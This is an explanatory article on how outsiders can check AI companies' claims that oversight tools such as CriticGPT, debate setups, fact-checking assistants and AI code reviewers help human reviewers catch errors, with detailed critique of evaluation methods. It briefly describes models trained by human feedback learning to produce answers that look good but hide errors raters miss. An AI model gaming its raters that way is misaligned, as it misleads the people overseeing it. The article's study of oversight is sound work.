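# How outsiders can check AI companies' claims that oversight tools help human reviewers

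## Oversight tools and why their benefits are hard to check from outside

An oversight tool is software, today usually an AI model, that helps a person, called the reviewer, judge whether an AI system's output is correct or safe. Some tools point out bugs in a program, and others find evidence about a factual statement. AI companies build these tools for their own staff and for customers, and they publish figures to show that reviewers do better with them. Outsiders can seldom check those figures, because companies keep most of the information behind them private.

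### Why companies build them

Much of the demand comes from programming, where AI agents write code faster than people can read it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used activity records from 718 firms to compare early adopters of coding agents with late adopters and non-adopters. In the August version of their paper, agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and the number of pull requests (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reviews before they are merged) by 23%. Reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November with newer data. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reported the new estimates, which put the increase at 44% for lines written and 56.1% for the wait for approval. By then 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, though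 people still did most of the reviewing. In a survey of engineers described in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A vendor of AI code review sponsored that survey, so it deserves less weight than the activity records.

The output is also getting harder to judge. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT's mistakes become more subtle as the model improves, and human raters have more trouble spotting them.

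Those ratings affect more than the single answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, people compare responses, and training then pushes the model toward the kind they preferred. If the raters consistently miss some type of error, the model can learn to produce answers that look good but contain it. Developers also use human judgments to evaluate finished models and monitor them in use. These judgments can decide whether something ships. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers credit their automated code reviewer with catching problems serious enough to block a launch.

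### The main forms

The simplest oversight tool is the written critique, a short text that names a flaw. CriticGPT, the critique model that OpenAI presented in 2024, wrote one about a function that was supposed to open files only from a permitted folder. The function only checked whether the file's path began with the folder's name, so a file in a folder with a similar name would have passed. In automated code review, a model critiques a whole pull request. It reads the change, can often search the rest of the codebase and run the code, and then posts comments for the programmer.

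In two-sided debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that each debater will expose weak points in the other's case, since a lone adviser has no reason to expose those in its own. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this in experiments with 507 people in all. Each participant chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, going from 51.25% to 48.75%. In earlier experiments, debate tended to help when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, and helped much less reliably otherwise.

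A fact-checking assistant is perhaps the easiest oversight tool to follow from output to verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe one they built at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Suppose a chatbot writes that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and remained the world's tallest structure until 1950. An assistant like theirs first splits the sentence into its two claims. It searches the web for evidence on each and picks out useful quotations, perhaps one about the Chrysler Building, which overtook the tower in 1930. Then it writes out its reasoning and rates both claims and the sentence as a whole. The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the most common rating as the assistant's verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. The reviewer reads some or all of this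 material, can search independently, and marks the sentence "Inaccurate". That mark may then become training data or help measure how often the chatbot makes mistakes.

### How a study measures the benefit

To find out whether such an assistant helps, researchers need a task set (the items that reviewers check), an answer key (a record of which items contain which errors), and a baseline (the condition with which they compare the assisted reviewers). Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini model. Carefully chosen raters had labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. One baseline in the DeepMind study was people working without the assistant, whose individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time.

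A grader, either a person or a model, also has to score the reviewers' work. Grading is mechanical when reviewers pick from a short list of labels, but it takes judgment when they write free-text comments, because the grader must decide whether a comment describes the error listed in the answer key or only something near it.

Free-text review also calls for two measures where a simple verdict needs one. Recall is the share of the real errors that the reviewer finds. Precision is the share of the reported errors that are real, and a reported error that is not real is a false alarm. Take an invented task set of 20 short programs whose answer key lists ten errors. One group of reviewers works alone, and a comparable group has the tool:

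| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 6 | 12 |
| Real errors among them | 5 | 8 |
| False alarms | 1 | 4 |
| Recall | 5 of 10, or 50% | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Precision | 5 of 6, or 83% | 8 of 12, or 67% |

The company that made this tool could truthfully announce that reviewers find 60% more errors with it, and a critic could truthfully reply that it quadruples false alarms. Which fact matters more depends on how much harm a missed error does and how much work a false alarm creates. Trębacz and colleagues define the value of a comment as the chance that it is correct times the loss it prevents, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the damage a false alarm does. They gave up some recall for higher precision because, they argue, programmers stop using a noisy tool.

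### The 2022 work on critiques

Researchers had proposed using AI to help people evaluate AI for some years before anyone trained a model specifically to write critiques for reviewers. That work began with *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022). The models it tested are long obsolete, so the results are weak evidence of what current tools can do, but the experiment's design and what OpenAI published afterward are still worth knowing.

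Reviewers looked for flaws in summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer text. The model wrote some of the summaries, people wrote others honestly, and the same people wrote a third set with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to detect. Reviewers worked either alone or with eight of the model's critiques on the screen, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The three kinds of summary, each with and without critiques, made six conditions, and for each question a different reviewer handled each condition.

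Reviewers with help wrote about 50% more critiques. The researchers recognized that this result is weak on its own, because people who see eight suggestions might accept bad ones. So they turned to the summaries with planted flaws, where the person who had planted the flaw could say whether a reviewer had found it. Recall on these flaws was 27% for unassisted reviewers and 45% for assisted ones. Precision hardly changed. The people who had planted the flaws judged 73% of the unassisted critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones.

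*AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI's short account of the work, acknowledges as a limitation that summarization is not difficult for people, who need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Another limitation is that the critique model learned from data written by the same pool of workers it then assisted.

But OpenAI released the records of the experiment: the critiques that reviewers saw, the ones they used or wrote themselves, their ratings, and the planted flaws. Outsiders can recalculate the 27% and 45% figures, or read the critiques and dispute which were valid. In principle, another team could show the stored critiques to new reviewers without having the model. By contrast, the 2025 post on OpenAI's code reviewer includes a chart of recall on known issues from the company's own codebase, but readers have no way to look at those issues.

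### What "independently checkable" means

A claim is independently checkable if someone with no stake in the result can find out whether it is wrong. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar idea, the verifiable claim, which is a falsifiable statement that evidence and arguments can bear on. This standard doesn't require mathematical proof, but it rules out much of what companies say because, as the paper notes, claims about AI development are often too vague to assess from public information. For example, "Our tool helps reviewers" is compatible with almost any result, whereas an outsider with the records could check the claim that "Reviewers with the tool found 45% of the planted flaws, against 27% without it."

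Outsiders may be unable to check even a detailed report. A company could describe at length how it recruited reviewers, what it paid them and how it scored their work, and readers still could not tell whether the account was accurate or whether the company had run other studies and dropped them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper that proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, similarly complains that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation and rarely lets readers see whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

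A claim that outsiders can check isn't necessarily true, and many figures they can't check are probably correct. Publishing a study's full details does, however, let others find its mistakes. In the debate experiment, for example, judges who read debates started at 41.3%, below the 50% that guessing between two statements would give, while judges with a single adviser started almost ten points higher. Debate may have done better partly because its judges had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues put their data and code online, so outsiders can look into that possibility.

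Whoever checks a tool's benefits also has to be free to report what they find. A company is under commercial pressure to launch, and the people who judge its safety work feel that pressure too. The auditing paper describes how the insiders who have access therefore have a conflict of interest, while outsiders without one usually lack access.

### What outsiders lack

The first thing outsiders lack is often the version of the tool that the company tested. Jain and colleagues compared ten forms of their fact-checking assistant. Reviewers over-relied on it when it displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict, meaning that they accepted its wrong judgments where they would have done better alone. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and quotations. The same model can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on what the tool displays, and an outsider cannot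 tell from a product name which version produced the published number. Companies also update their systems constantly, so even an accurate number can be out of date within weeks.

Companies' claims also usually omit the tasks used in the test. Saunders and colleagues chose longer passages for their experiment to see a larger effect from assistance. This was reasonable for a first test, and they disclosed it, but a reader who did not know about it would expect the same gain on short texts.

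A company may say only that it used "expert reviewers." But how much practice they had with the task can determine whether a tool helps them. In the DeepMind study, reviewers got better at the task over time, and eventually even the quotations stopped helping them, while the forms of assistance that steered them toward a verdict made them worse. A gain that a company measured on newcomers may not exist for staff who use the tool every day.

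Outsiders most need the raw judgments, meaning what each reviewer reported on each item and how the grader scored it. In the earlier invented example, assisted reviewers raised four false alarms. If three of those were real errors missing from the answer key, the key should list 13 errors. Assisted precision would then rise from 67% to 92%, and unassisted recall would fall from 50% to 38%, assuming the unassisted reviewers missed all three. Outsiders couldn't detect this mistake from the published percentages. Here it makes the tool look worse than it is, but a mistake in the key could just as easily make a tool look better than it is.

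Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this information. Test items may come from private code, and judgments may contain users' data. The auditing paper accepts that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential.

This gap matters more because companies have begun to rely on these tools as safeguards. Trębacz and colleagues called their code reviewer a "dependable safety layer", but warned in the same post that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. In the survey Kerner described, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote, and only 14% said they had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

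Once a company relies on the tool, an error in the published figure makes its risk estimate wrong too. Suppose a year's AI-written code contains 1,000 serious bugs, and the company believes that assisted reviewers catch 80% of them, so it plans for 200 to get through. If reviewers actually catch 50%, 500 get through, and a team that trusts the higher figure has little reason to look for the other 300.

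## What a claim that a tool "improves reviewers" can mean

A company that announces that its oversight tool "improves reviewers" may mean any of five things:

- The tool finds errors.
- Reviewers find more errors with the tool than without it.
- Reviewers with the tool do better than the tool does alone.
- Fewer errors get past review and into use.
- An AI system trained on the assisted reviews turns out better.

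One of these can be true while others are false. In the earlier invented example of 20 programs with ten errors, reviewers found five errors alone and eight with the tool. If the tool alone finds nine, it does find errors and help reviewers, but the company would catch more errors by using the tool without them. If the only error that would have harmed users is one of the two that reviewers miss even with the tool, users don't benefit from the reviewers having it.

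Medical researchers separate claims of this kind with a six-level scale, which Fryback and Thornbury proposed for diagnostic imaging in 1991 and others have since adapted to AI software. As *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* explains, one level covers the software's accuracy by itself and the next covers its effect on the diagnosis. Most studies address the lower levels. In its 2023 analysis, *Artificial intelligence in radiology* examined 421 papers on 173 commercial products. Of these papers, 57% measured the software's own accuracy, and about 24% looked at its effects on diagnosis, patients or society.

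### The evidence that each claim needs

A company can show that a tool finds errors by running it on tasks with an answer key and reporting its recall and precision. This costs little because it needs no reviewers, but it doesn't show what people will do with the tool's output.

To show that reviewers find more errors with the tool, the company has to recruit people, randomly choose who gets the tool, and score everyone against the same answer key. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 66 law students. The students checked debt collection cases that a court could decide for the plaintiff because the defendant had not responded. For each legal requirement, the tool recommended "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and cited passages from the case file. Students with the tool were right 5.3 percentage points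 more often on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time.

Even here, accuracy rose mainly because assisted students rejected fewer sound cases, not because they found more errors. On the requirement that the plaintiff document the balance owed, for example, precision rose from 30% to 57%, while recall rose from 79% to 86%, or one more defect found out of 14. A court would welcome both changes, but a company that described this result as "reviewers catch more errors" would be exaggerating.

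Sometimes a tool only makes reviewers faster. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for checking the work of AI agents. People using it found errors faster and reported more confidence, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Saving time is useful, but extra confidence without extra accuracy could do harm, since a confident reviewer has less reason to look again.

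A study also needs results for the tool working alone to show that reviewers add something to it. In the study by Worledge and colleagues, assisted students beat the tool on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three percentage points, and the researchers did not show that this advantage was statistically significant. On the remaining requirement, the tool alone was right 93% of the time and the assisted students 91%. A study can therefore be large enough to detect that a tool helps reviewers but too small to tell whether they do better than the tool alone.

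Whether a tool reduces the number of errors in the work people end up using depends on what happens outside the study. Programmers might write less carefully because they expect the tool to catch their mistakes, or reviewers might spend the time they save on other work. To measure the effect, a company would have to compare the errors that surface later in work reviewed with the tool and work reviewed without it over the same period. Trębacz and colleagues claimed such a reduction for OpenAI's code reviewer, writing that fewer merged pull requests now need follow-up bug fixes, but they gave no number, period or comparison group.

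The court study contains a better starting point, an audit of 188 cases in which the court had already granted judgment. The audit found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment. Repeating it after the court adopted the tool, ideally while some staff still worked without the tool, could show whether fewer bad judgments got through.

To test the claim about training, researchers have to train one system on assisted reviews and another on unassisted reviews, then compare them. *RLTHF* (2025) reports a similar test, although it mixed labels from people and AI and did not study assisted reviewers. The researchers trained language models on different sets of preference labels and measured how often each model's answers beat the starting model's. Training on human labels gave a win rate of 55.7% on one dataset, against 49.2% for AI labels, and 60.2% against 59.2% on another. A mixture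 in which people labeled only a selected 6–7% of the examples did better than human labels throughout. The benefit of a given kind of labeling therefore varied a lot with the data, and nobody could have worked it out from the labelers' performance alone.

A tool that suits one of these purposes may be wrong for another. Trębacz and colleagues favored precision in their code reviewer, but they argue that an automated checker used in training should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that makes it over-sensitive.

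### How OpenAI tested CriticGPT

CriticGPT is a useful case because OpenAI promoted it with one short sentence and also published a long paper about it. The tool itself is now outdated. Trębacz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI had designed it for simpler tasks and that it wasn't suitable for practical deployment. But the paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), describes the evaluation in enough detail for readers to follow most of it.

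The items came almost entirely from OpenAI's training data for ChatGPT. The researchers chose answers that were at least half Python code, kept the largest block of code in each, and made two task sets.

For one task set, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and explained each one as if they had caught it in code review. They also ran a critique model on the altered code, and OpenAI asked them to confirm that the model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but the procedure made the bugs noticeably harder for both the research team and the models to find.

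In the other task set, the bugs occurred naturally, and an earlier contractor had given each answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem. These bugs were more realistic than the planted ones, but easier to find and less severe. The set was also unavoidably biased because someone had already caught every bug in it. It therefore left out the bugs that people overlook, which are the ones reviewers most need a tool to find.

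Contractors then reviewed the code. Their median reported experience with Python was five years. They could run the code and consult manuals, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They wrote some critiques without help. For others, the researchers filled in the response beforehand with CriticGPT's critique, and the contractor could keep, edit or delete its comments and add new ones. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but added their own less often. This may be because the tool had left little to add, or because people search less hard when they start from a finished text. The study's design can't separate these two explanations.

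Graders saw a description of a program's known bug and four critiques of the program side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught that bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick (a trivial complaint) or a fake problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall compared with the others. From these ratings, the researchers calculated preference rates, which are how often one kind of critique scored higher than another, counting a tie as half a win.

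The graders came from the same pool of contractors as the reviewers. No contractor graded their own critiques, which was a sensible precaution, because contractors tended to rate their own work too highly. A subtler problem remains, however, and it comes from the way OpenAI trained the tool. Contractors from this pool had rated large numbers of critiques, a second model had learned to predict their overall ratings, and training had then pushed CriticGPT toward critiques with high predicted ratings. When it came to the test, CriticGPT generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and the system picked the one with the highest score:

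score = predicted rating + (length weight × number of passages flagged)

OpenAI tuned the tool to earn high ratings from these contractors, then measured its success partly by their ratings. The ratings could still be right, because graders were asked to favor accurate and comprehensive critiques. But graders from outside the pool would have provided a stronger test, since they might not share its tastes in style. McAleese and colleagues warn that style influences preference rates, which can overstate a model's performance.

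Raising the length weight in the formula produces longer lists, which include more real bugs but also more false alarms. Unless otherwise noted, the CriticGPT results come from a middle setting that flagged four passages on average. The researchers acknowledged not knowing which setting would help reviewers most.

### Where "60% of the time" comes from

OpenAI's announcement began by saying that people who get help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time." Many readers would take this to mean that assisted reviewers found more bugs in 60% of cases. Soon afterward, heise online's news report *CriticGPT* changed the claim, saying that people who code with both ChatGPT and CriticGPT perform "60 percent better" than people who use only ChatGPT.

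Further down, the announcement explains the figure differently, saying that a second contractor preferred the assisted person's critique more than 60% of the time. "Outperform" therefore means that a grader preferred one critique to the other. An appendix to the paper gives the precise figure: on the natural bugs, graders preferred assisted critiques to unassisted ones 60.4% of the time.

A 60% preference rate can reflect very different effects on the number of bugs found. Suppose graders compare 100 pairs of critiques, each pair with one assisted and one unassisted. If both reviewers always find the same bugs, graders might still prefer the assisted critique in 60 pairs because of its wording, and the tool would add nothing to recall. Alternatively, the assisted reviewer might find a bug that the other missed in 20 pairs and be preferred in all of those, while the remaining 80 pairs split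 evenly. The assisted critiques would again be preferred in 60 pairs, but the tool would have raised recall by 20 percentage points. OpenAI's 2022 study of summaries avoided this ambiguity by reporting recall on the planted flaws.

The appendix gives intervals for its preference rates, but they are 69% intervals, and readers of scientific papers are used to 95%. If OpenAI repeated the experiment many times, about 31% of intervals calculated its way would miss the true rate, compared with 5% of the usual kind. Anyone can do the conversion. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, describes the standard method, which uses the fact that a 95% interval from a large sample extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. The standard error is a measure of how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. For the 60.4% figure, the steps are:

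1. The published interval runs from 58.0% to 62.8%, which is 2.4 percentage points on each side of 60.4%. It is symmetrical, as the method requires.
2. In a normal distribution, 69% of values lie within 1.015 standard errors of the center. The standard error is therefore 2.4 ÷ 1.015, or about 2.36 points.
3. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 4.6 points on each side.
4. The 95% interval runs from 60.4 − 4.6 to 60.4 + 4.6, or from about 56% to 65%.

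The same calculation works for the other two comparisons in the appendix:

| Comparison on natural bugs | Preference rate | Published 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors with CriticGPT vs. contractors alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 55.8–65.0% |
| CriticGPT alone vs. contractors alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 58.4–67.2% |
| CriticGPT alone vs. ChatGPT alone | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 56.7–68.7% |

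Even the wider intervals stay above 50%, so the preference for assisted critiques is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. However, the intervals may be too narrow. A standard error of 2.36 points is roughly what 430 independent comparisons would produce, but McAleese and colleagues do not state how many comparisons they collected or how many contractors took part. If a few contractors with strong preferences supplied many of the ratings, the comparisons weren't independent, and intervals that ignored this would understate the uncertainty.

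The announcement's opening sentence left out another result in the table. Against the same baseline of unassisted contractors, CriticGPT alone scored 62.8%, 2.4 points more than contractors who had its help. Sampling error could easily produce a gap that small, so it doesn't show that people made the critiques worse, but there is also no sign on this measure that they made them better. Other results in the paper suggest that people did contribute something, because assisted contractors wrote critiques about as comprehensive as the tool's own, with fewer nitpicks and fake problems.

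Another experiment in the paper resembles a direct measure of extra errors found. The researchers ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless," most of it not code. Where the tool reported a problem, a contractor rechecked the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the critique had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor checked "flawless" answers without critiques, the rate was 6%.

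The 24% covers only answers in which the tool had reported a problem, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general, so the two figures don't show that the tool quadruples the number of errors found. If the tool reported a problem in a quarter of all answers, then 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total, and the advantage would vanish. McAleese and colleagues do not give the share of answers in which the tool reported a problem. They do report that it found hundreds of errors in this data, which is decent evidence that it finds errors people miss, but doesn't show how many more errors reviewers would find with the tool than by looking twice without it.

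### Results that count against CriticGPT

The paper is clearer than the announcement about false alarms. Unassisted contractors reported far fewer nitpicks and fake problems than CriticGPT did, and assisted contractors fell in between, so the tool led people to raise more false alarms than they would have raised alone. In its announcement, OpenAI said that assisted critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone and contained fewer hallucinated bugs than those of the model working alone. Both statements are correct, but each uses the baseline that makes assistance look good. A chart below the sentence shows all three conditions, and OpenAI lists as a limitation that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated problem.

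Graders agreed fairly well on whether a critique included a particular known bug, but less well on whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the code was ordinary low-rated code with no reference bug. Agreement was markedly better for planted bugs, where graders had a description of the bug. Random disagreement pulls a preference rate toward 50%, so the true preference rate for assisted critiques could be higher than the measured 60.4%. Tastes that graders share could instead create a preference unrelated to finding bugs.

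The most awkward result comes from competitive programming problems, which have test suites that let the researchers establish which programs were correct without relying on human judgment. They gave contractors two programs for the same problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and asked them to pick the correct one within 20 minutes without running any code. Giving the contractors critiques of both programs did not significantly help. McAleese and colleagues call these results "broadly negative."

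They suspect that the way they selected the programs caused this result. To find pairs that contractors struggled to tell apart, they had to generate very many solutions, and the remaining bugs were too subtle for a single critique to catch. They also used an early critique model, without the step of choosing among 28 candidates. These explanations are reasonable, and the experiment doesn't refute the finding on everyday code. But it was the paper's most direct test of whether a critique model helps people reach the right judgment, and the paper reports it in an appendix, while the announcement doesn't mention it.

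OpenAI built CriticGPT to improve the training of its models but did not test whether it would do so. McAleese and colleagues write that the ideal experiment would train models on reviews with and without critiques and compare the code that the models then write. They considered this too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models. They add that this assumption could fail because a critique model might introduce its own consistent biases into the reviews, and the trained models could learn them. The study also did not address whether fewer errors would reach users.

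Outsiders can't settle these matters by reanalyzing the data. OpenAI did not release the dataset, because the material had been used to train the production version of ChatGPT. The paper includes the rating form and a few sample critiques on questions from another team's published study, so readers can see what OpenAI asked the graders and what the tool's output looked like. But they cannot check any of the ratings behind the 60.4%.

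### The claim in one sentence

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a way to expose gaps like these. It contains 33 guidelines for experiments that give AI access to some people and not to others, along with four levels of transparency for grading such studies. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines leads to better research, but one of the paper's suggestions is useful regardless. It proposes that a well-defined claim should fit into a single sentence, and that a claim that won't fit has probably gone further than the evidence. Adapted to oversight tools, the sentence reads:

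> Among [reviewers] doing [task], access to [tool] changed [outcome] by [effect with 95% interval] compared with [baseline] over [period]. Applying this result beyond [scope] would need more evidence.

The court study fits without much trouble:

In a study of 66 law students checking debt collection cases, a tool that gave recommendations with citations raised accuracy on the average legal requirement by 5.3 percentage points (95% interval roughly 3 to 8), compared with students who had the same checklist but no tool. The study took place in one four-hour session that included training. Applying the result to experienced court staff, who spend about four minutes on a case, would need more evidence.

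The interval in that sentence is an estimate. Worledge and colleagues published a p-value of 0.0001, from which Cochrane's method gives a standard error of about 1.4 points.

The CriticGPT claim leaves more blanks:

Contractors from ChatGPT's training pool reviewed short pieces of Python code in which someone had already found a bug. Graders from the same pool preferred critiques by contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique over those by contractors working alone 60.4% of the time (95% interval about 56 to 65). The size of the change in the share of bugs found is not stated, nor are the number of contractors, the number of pieces of code, the method of assignment, or the period covered. Applying the result to longer programs, or to bugs that nobody had caught before, would need more evidence.

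Without releasing any of ChatGPT's training data, OpenAI could have reported the missing details, including the numbers of contractors and programs, the dates, and how it decided which reviews would start from a critique. The share of bugs found would have been the most informative addition. OpenAI probably had that figure too, because the graders' form included a question about whether each critique had caught the known bug.

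## The tasks on which the tool is tested

A tool can score well on one set of tasks and close to zero on another. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five AI models as code reviewers on 100 small code changes with planted bugs and on 50 real pull requests. The models were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall into a single number from 0 to 1. The best model scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests.

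The difference between planted and natural bugs explains only part of that drop. The median real pull request was 117 lines long, against 5 for the planted examples. The answer key for the real pull requests was also crude, because it treated every line a bug fix had removed or changed as the location of the bug, and real fixes often include reformatting and unrelated changes. On 50 real pull requests from another benchmark, where people had curated the answer key, the same model scored 0.364. A company could publish any of these three numbers as its tool's accuracy at code review.

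### How the choice of items shapes the result

Excluding a few test items can change a result a lot. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 models whether pieces of hardware design code met their specifications. The first version of the benchmark had 120 supposedly faulty designs, and six of them accounted for half of all the missed errors. Those six were not actually faulty, but had failed their tests because of quirks in the simulation software. Mahmud was right to remove them, and reported the removal. But a company could also halve its published miss rate by dropping six items that made its tool look bad and not reporting it.

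The difficulty of the test tasks can hide a tool's benefit as well as create one. A tool adds little if unassisted reviewers already find nearly every error, and nothing if the errors are so obscure that it misses them too. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors of three severities in recent scientific papers. For example, a subtle mathematical error was a wrong sign on a minor term, and a blatant numerical error made percentages add up to more than 100. Most systems found more of the blatant errors, so any average across the three levels depends on how many of each the researchers planted.

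A tool may also do better on material that resembles its training data. Zubeldia and colleagues used only papers that appeared after every model's knowledge cut-off, so no model could have memorized them. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given the same detailed instructions in both fields, caught 58% of the planted citation errors in machine learning papers and 18% of those in astrophysics papers. Some of the machine learning errors were easier to spot from general knowledge, but the models' training also seemed to have covered that field's literature better. By contrast, a system that always fetched and read the cited papers scored about the same in both fields. Similarly, a code-review tool trained on its maker's own codebase might do better on that code than on a customer's.

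The most misleading way to choose test items is to pick them after seeing how reviewers did on them. Suppose reviewers find any given error half the time, with or without the tool. In a pilot, unassisted reviewers look for 100 errors and miss 50. The company keeps those 50 as its "hard" set and gives them to reviewers with the tool, who find about 25. The tool seems to recover half of what people miss, but a second group of unassisted reviewers would also have found about 25.

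The choice of tasks can also make a tool look worse, as it did when OpenAI asked for planted bugs that a critique model had missed at least once. Mahmud built a hard set from the 22 design pairs on which at least half of the models had made a mistake. Average accuracy was 86% on the full benchmark and 67% on this set, and Mahmud warns that the lower figure is not an unbiased estimate of those models' accuracy.

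### Planted and natural errors

Researchers who plant an error know where it is, so they can measure recall. They can also choose which kinds of error to include and compare each flawed item with its correct version. Natural errors are the ones reviewers actually face, but a set of them usually contains only errors that someone has already found, as in the CriticGPT study, so researchers can't calculate true recall.

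One solution is to measure precision on natural errors and recall on planted ones. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker of scientific papers in this way. For precision, people judged 316 problems that the checker had reported in 60 published papers. For recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers. One weakness is that the precision sample included only papers in which the checker had already flagged something potentially serious.

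Results on planted errors don't necessarily carry over to natural ones. Mahmud made the cleanest comparison, using 42 hardware designs that each had a version with a planted bug, one with a natural bug and one that was correct. Each planted bug was a change to a single operator, while the natural bugs were mistakes AI models made when trying to write the design. Across 504 judgments of each kind, the reviewing models missed few bugs, but they missed about three times as many natural ones (28) as planted ones (9). Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, whereas a bug in model-written code is surrounded by lines that the model generated to look right.

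Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, found a much larger gap, though their comparison was looser. They had a model insert contradictions into AI conference papers, and their review system detected more than 70% of those that contradicted a paper's main claim. On papers withdrawn by their authors because of a real error, it detected 16% of the errors under strict scoring and 26% under lenient scoring. But the withdrawn papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was built for machine learning. Some of the planted errors may also have been easy to detect because they did not fit coherently with the sentences around them. Human raters found this problem in 34% of a sample of 50.

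There is some evidence that planted bugs resemble natural ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) showed experienced Python programmers 100 of its own planted bugs mixed with 100 from DebugBench, an older collection whose bugs the paper describes as naturally occurring. The programmers could not reliably tell which were which. However, *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) attributes bugs in DebugBench to GPT-4 and criticizes some as unrealistic, with comments in the code such as "Here is the bug." The programmers may therefore have been comparing two sets of planted bugs, in which case the result is little evidence that planted bugs resemble natural ones.

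Better ways of planting bugs may narrow the gap between planted bugs and real ones. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) compares asking a model to insert a bug with asking it to rewrite working code, which sometimes introduces a bug by accident. Human judges preferred the accidental bugs by a wide margin, and rewriting is closer to how programmers make mistakes.

All of these studies tested tools without reviewers. If people also find planted errors easier to catch than natural ones, they would need less help with them, so a test on planted errors could understate how much a tool helps. If people find planted errors harder to catch, the test could overstate the benefit. A company that measures assisted reviewers on planted errors therefore also needs at least a smaller test on natural ones.

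### Two tests with errors planted in scientific papers

AI review of scientific papers is a useful example of what planted errors can reveal, because researchers have published the errors as well as the scores. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors, ten in each of ten psychology papers, and ran the papers through general AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

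For all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. In one case, Litvak deleted the authors' statement that they had registered their study plan in advance and had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful reviewer might ask whether the authors had run many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

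People may not share LLM judges' weakness at spotting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians checking AI-drafted patient messages caught between a quarter and a third of both the omissions and the factual errors. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a set of test tasks without omissions would leave out the errors on which a tool helps reviewers least.

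Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right. Many could have been, since the original papers presumably had flaws too. But the benchmark does not penalize wrong comments, and the more successful systems tended to comment more.

The score of 71 also depends on how hard Litvak made the errors. The first version was too easy for the models, so Litvak revised it over several rounds, partly by deleting text. Litvak spread the errors in the final set evenly across categories, but nobody knows how common each category is in real papers.

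The AAAI conference, a large meeting for AI research, ran a bigger test alongside a real deployment. For its 2026 meeting, it gave an AI-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 783 errors that a model had planted in 120 papers from the previous year's conference, and compared it with a review written from a single prompt. Two people inspected 35 of the planted errors and judged whether a reviewer ought to raise them.

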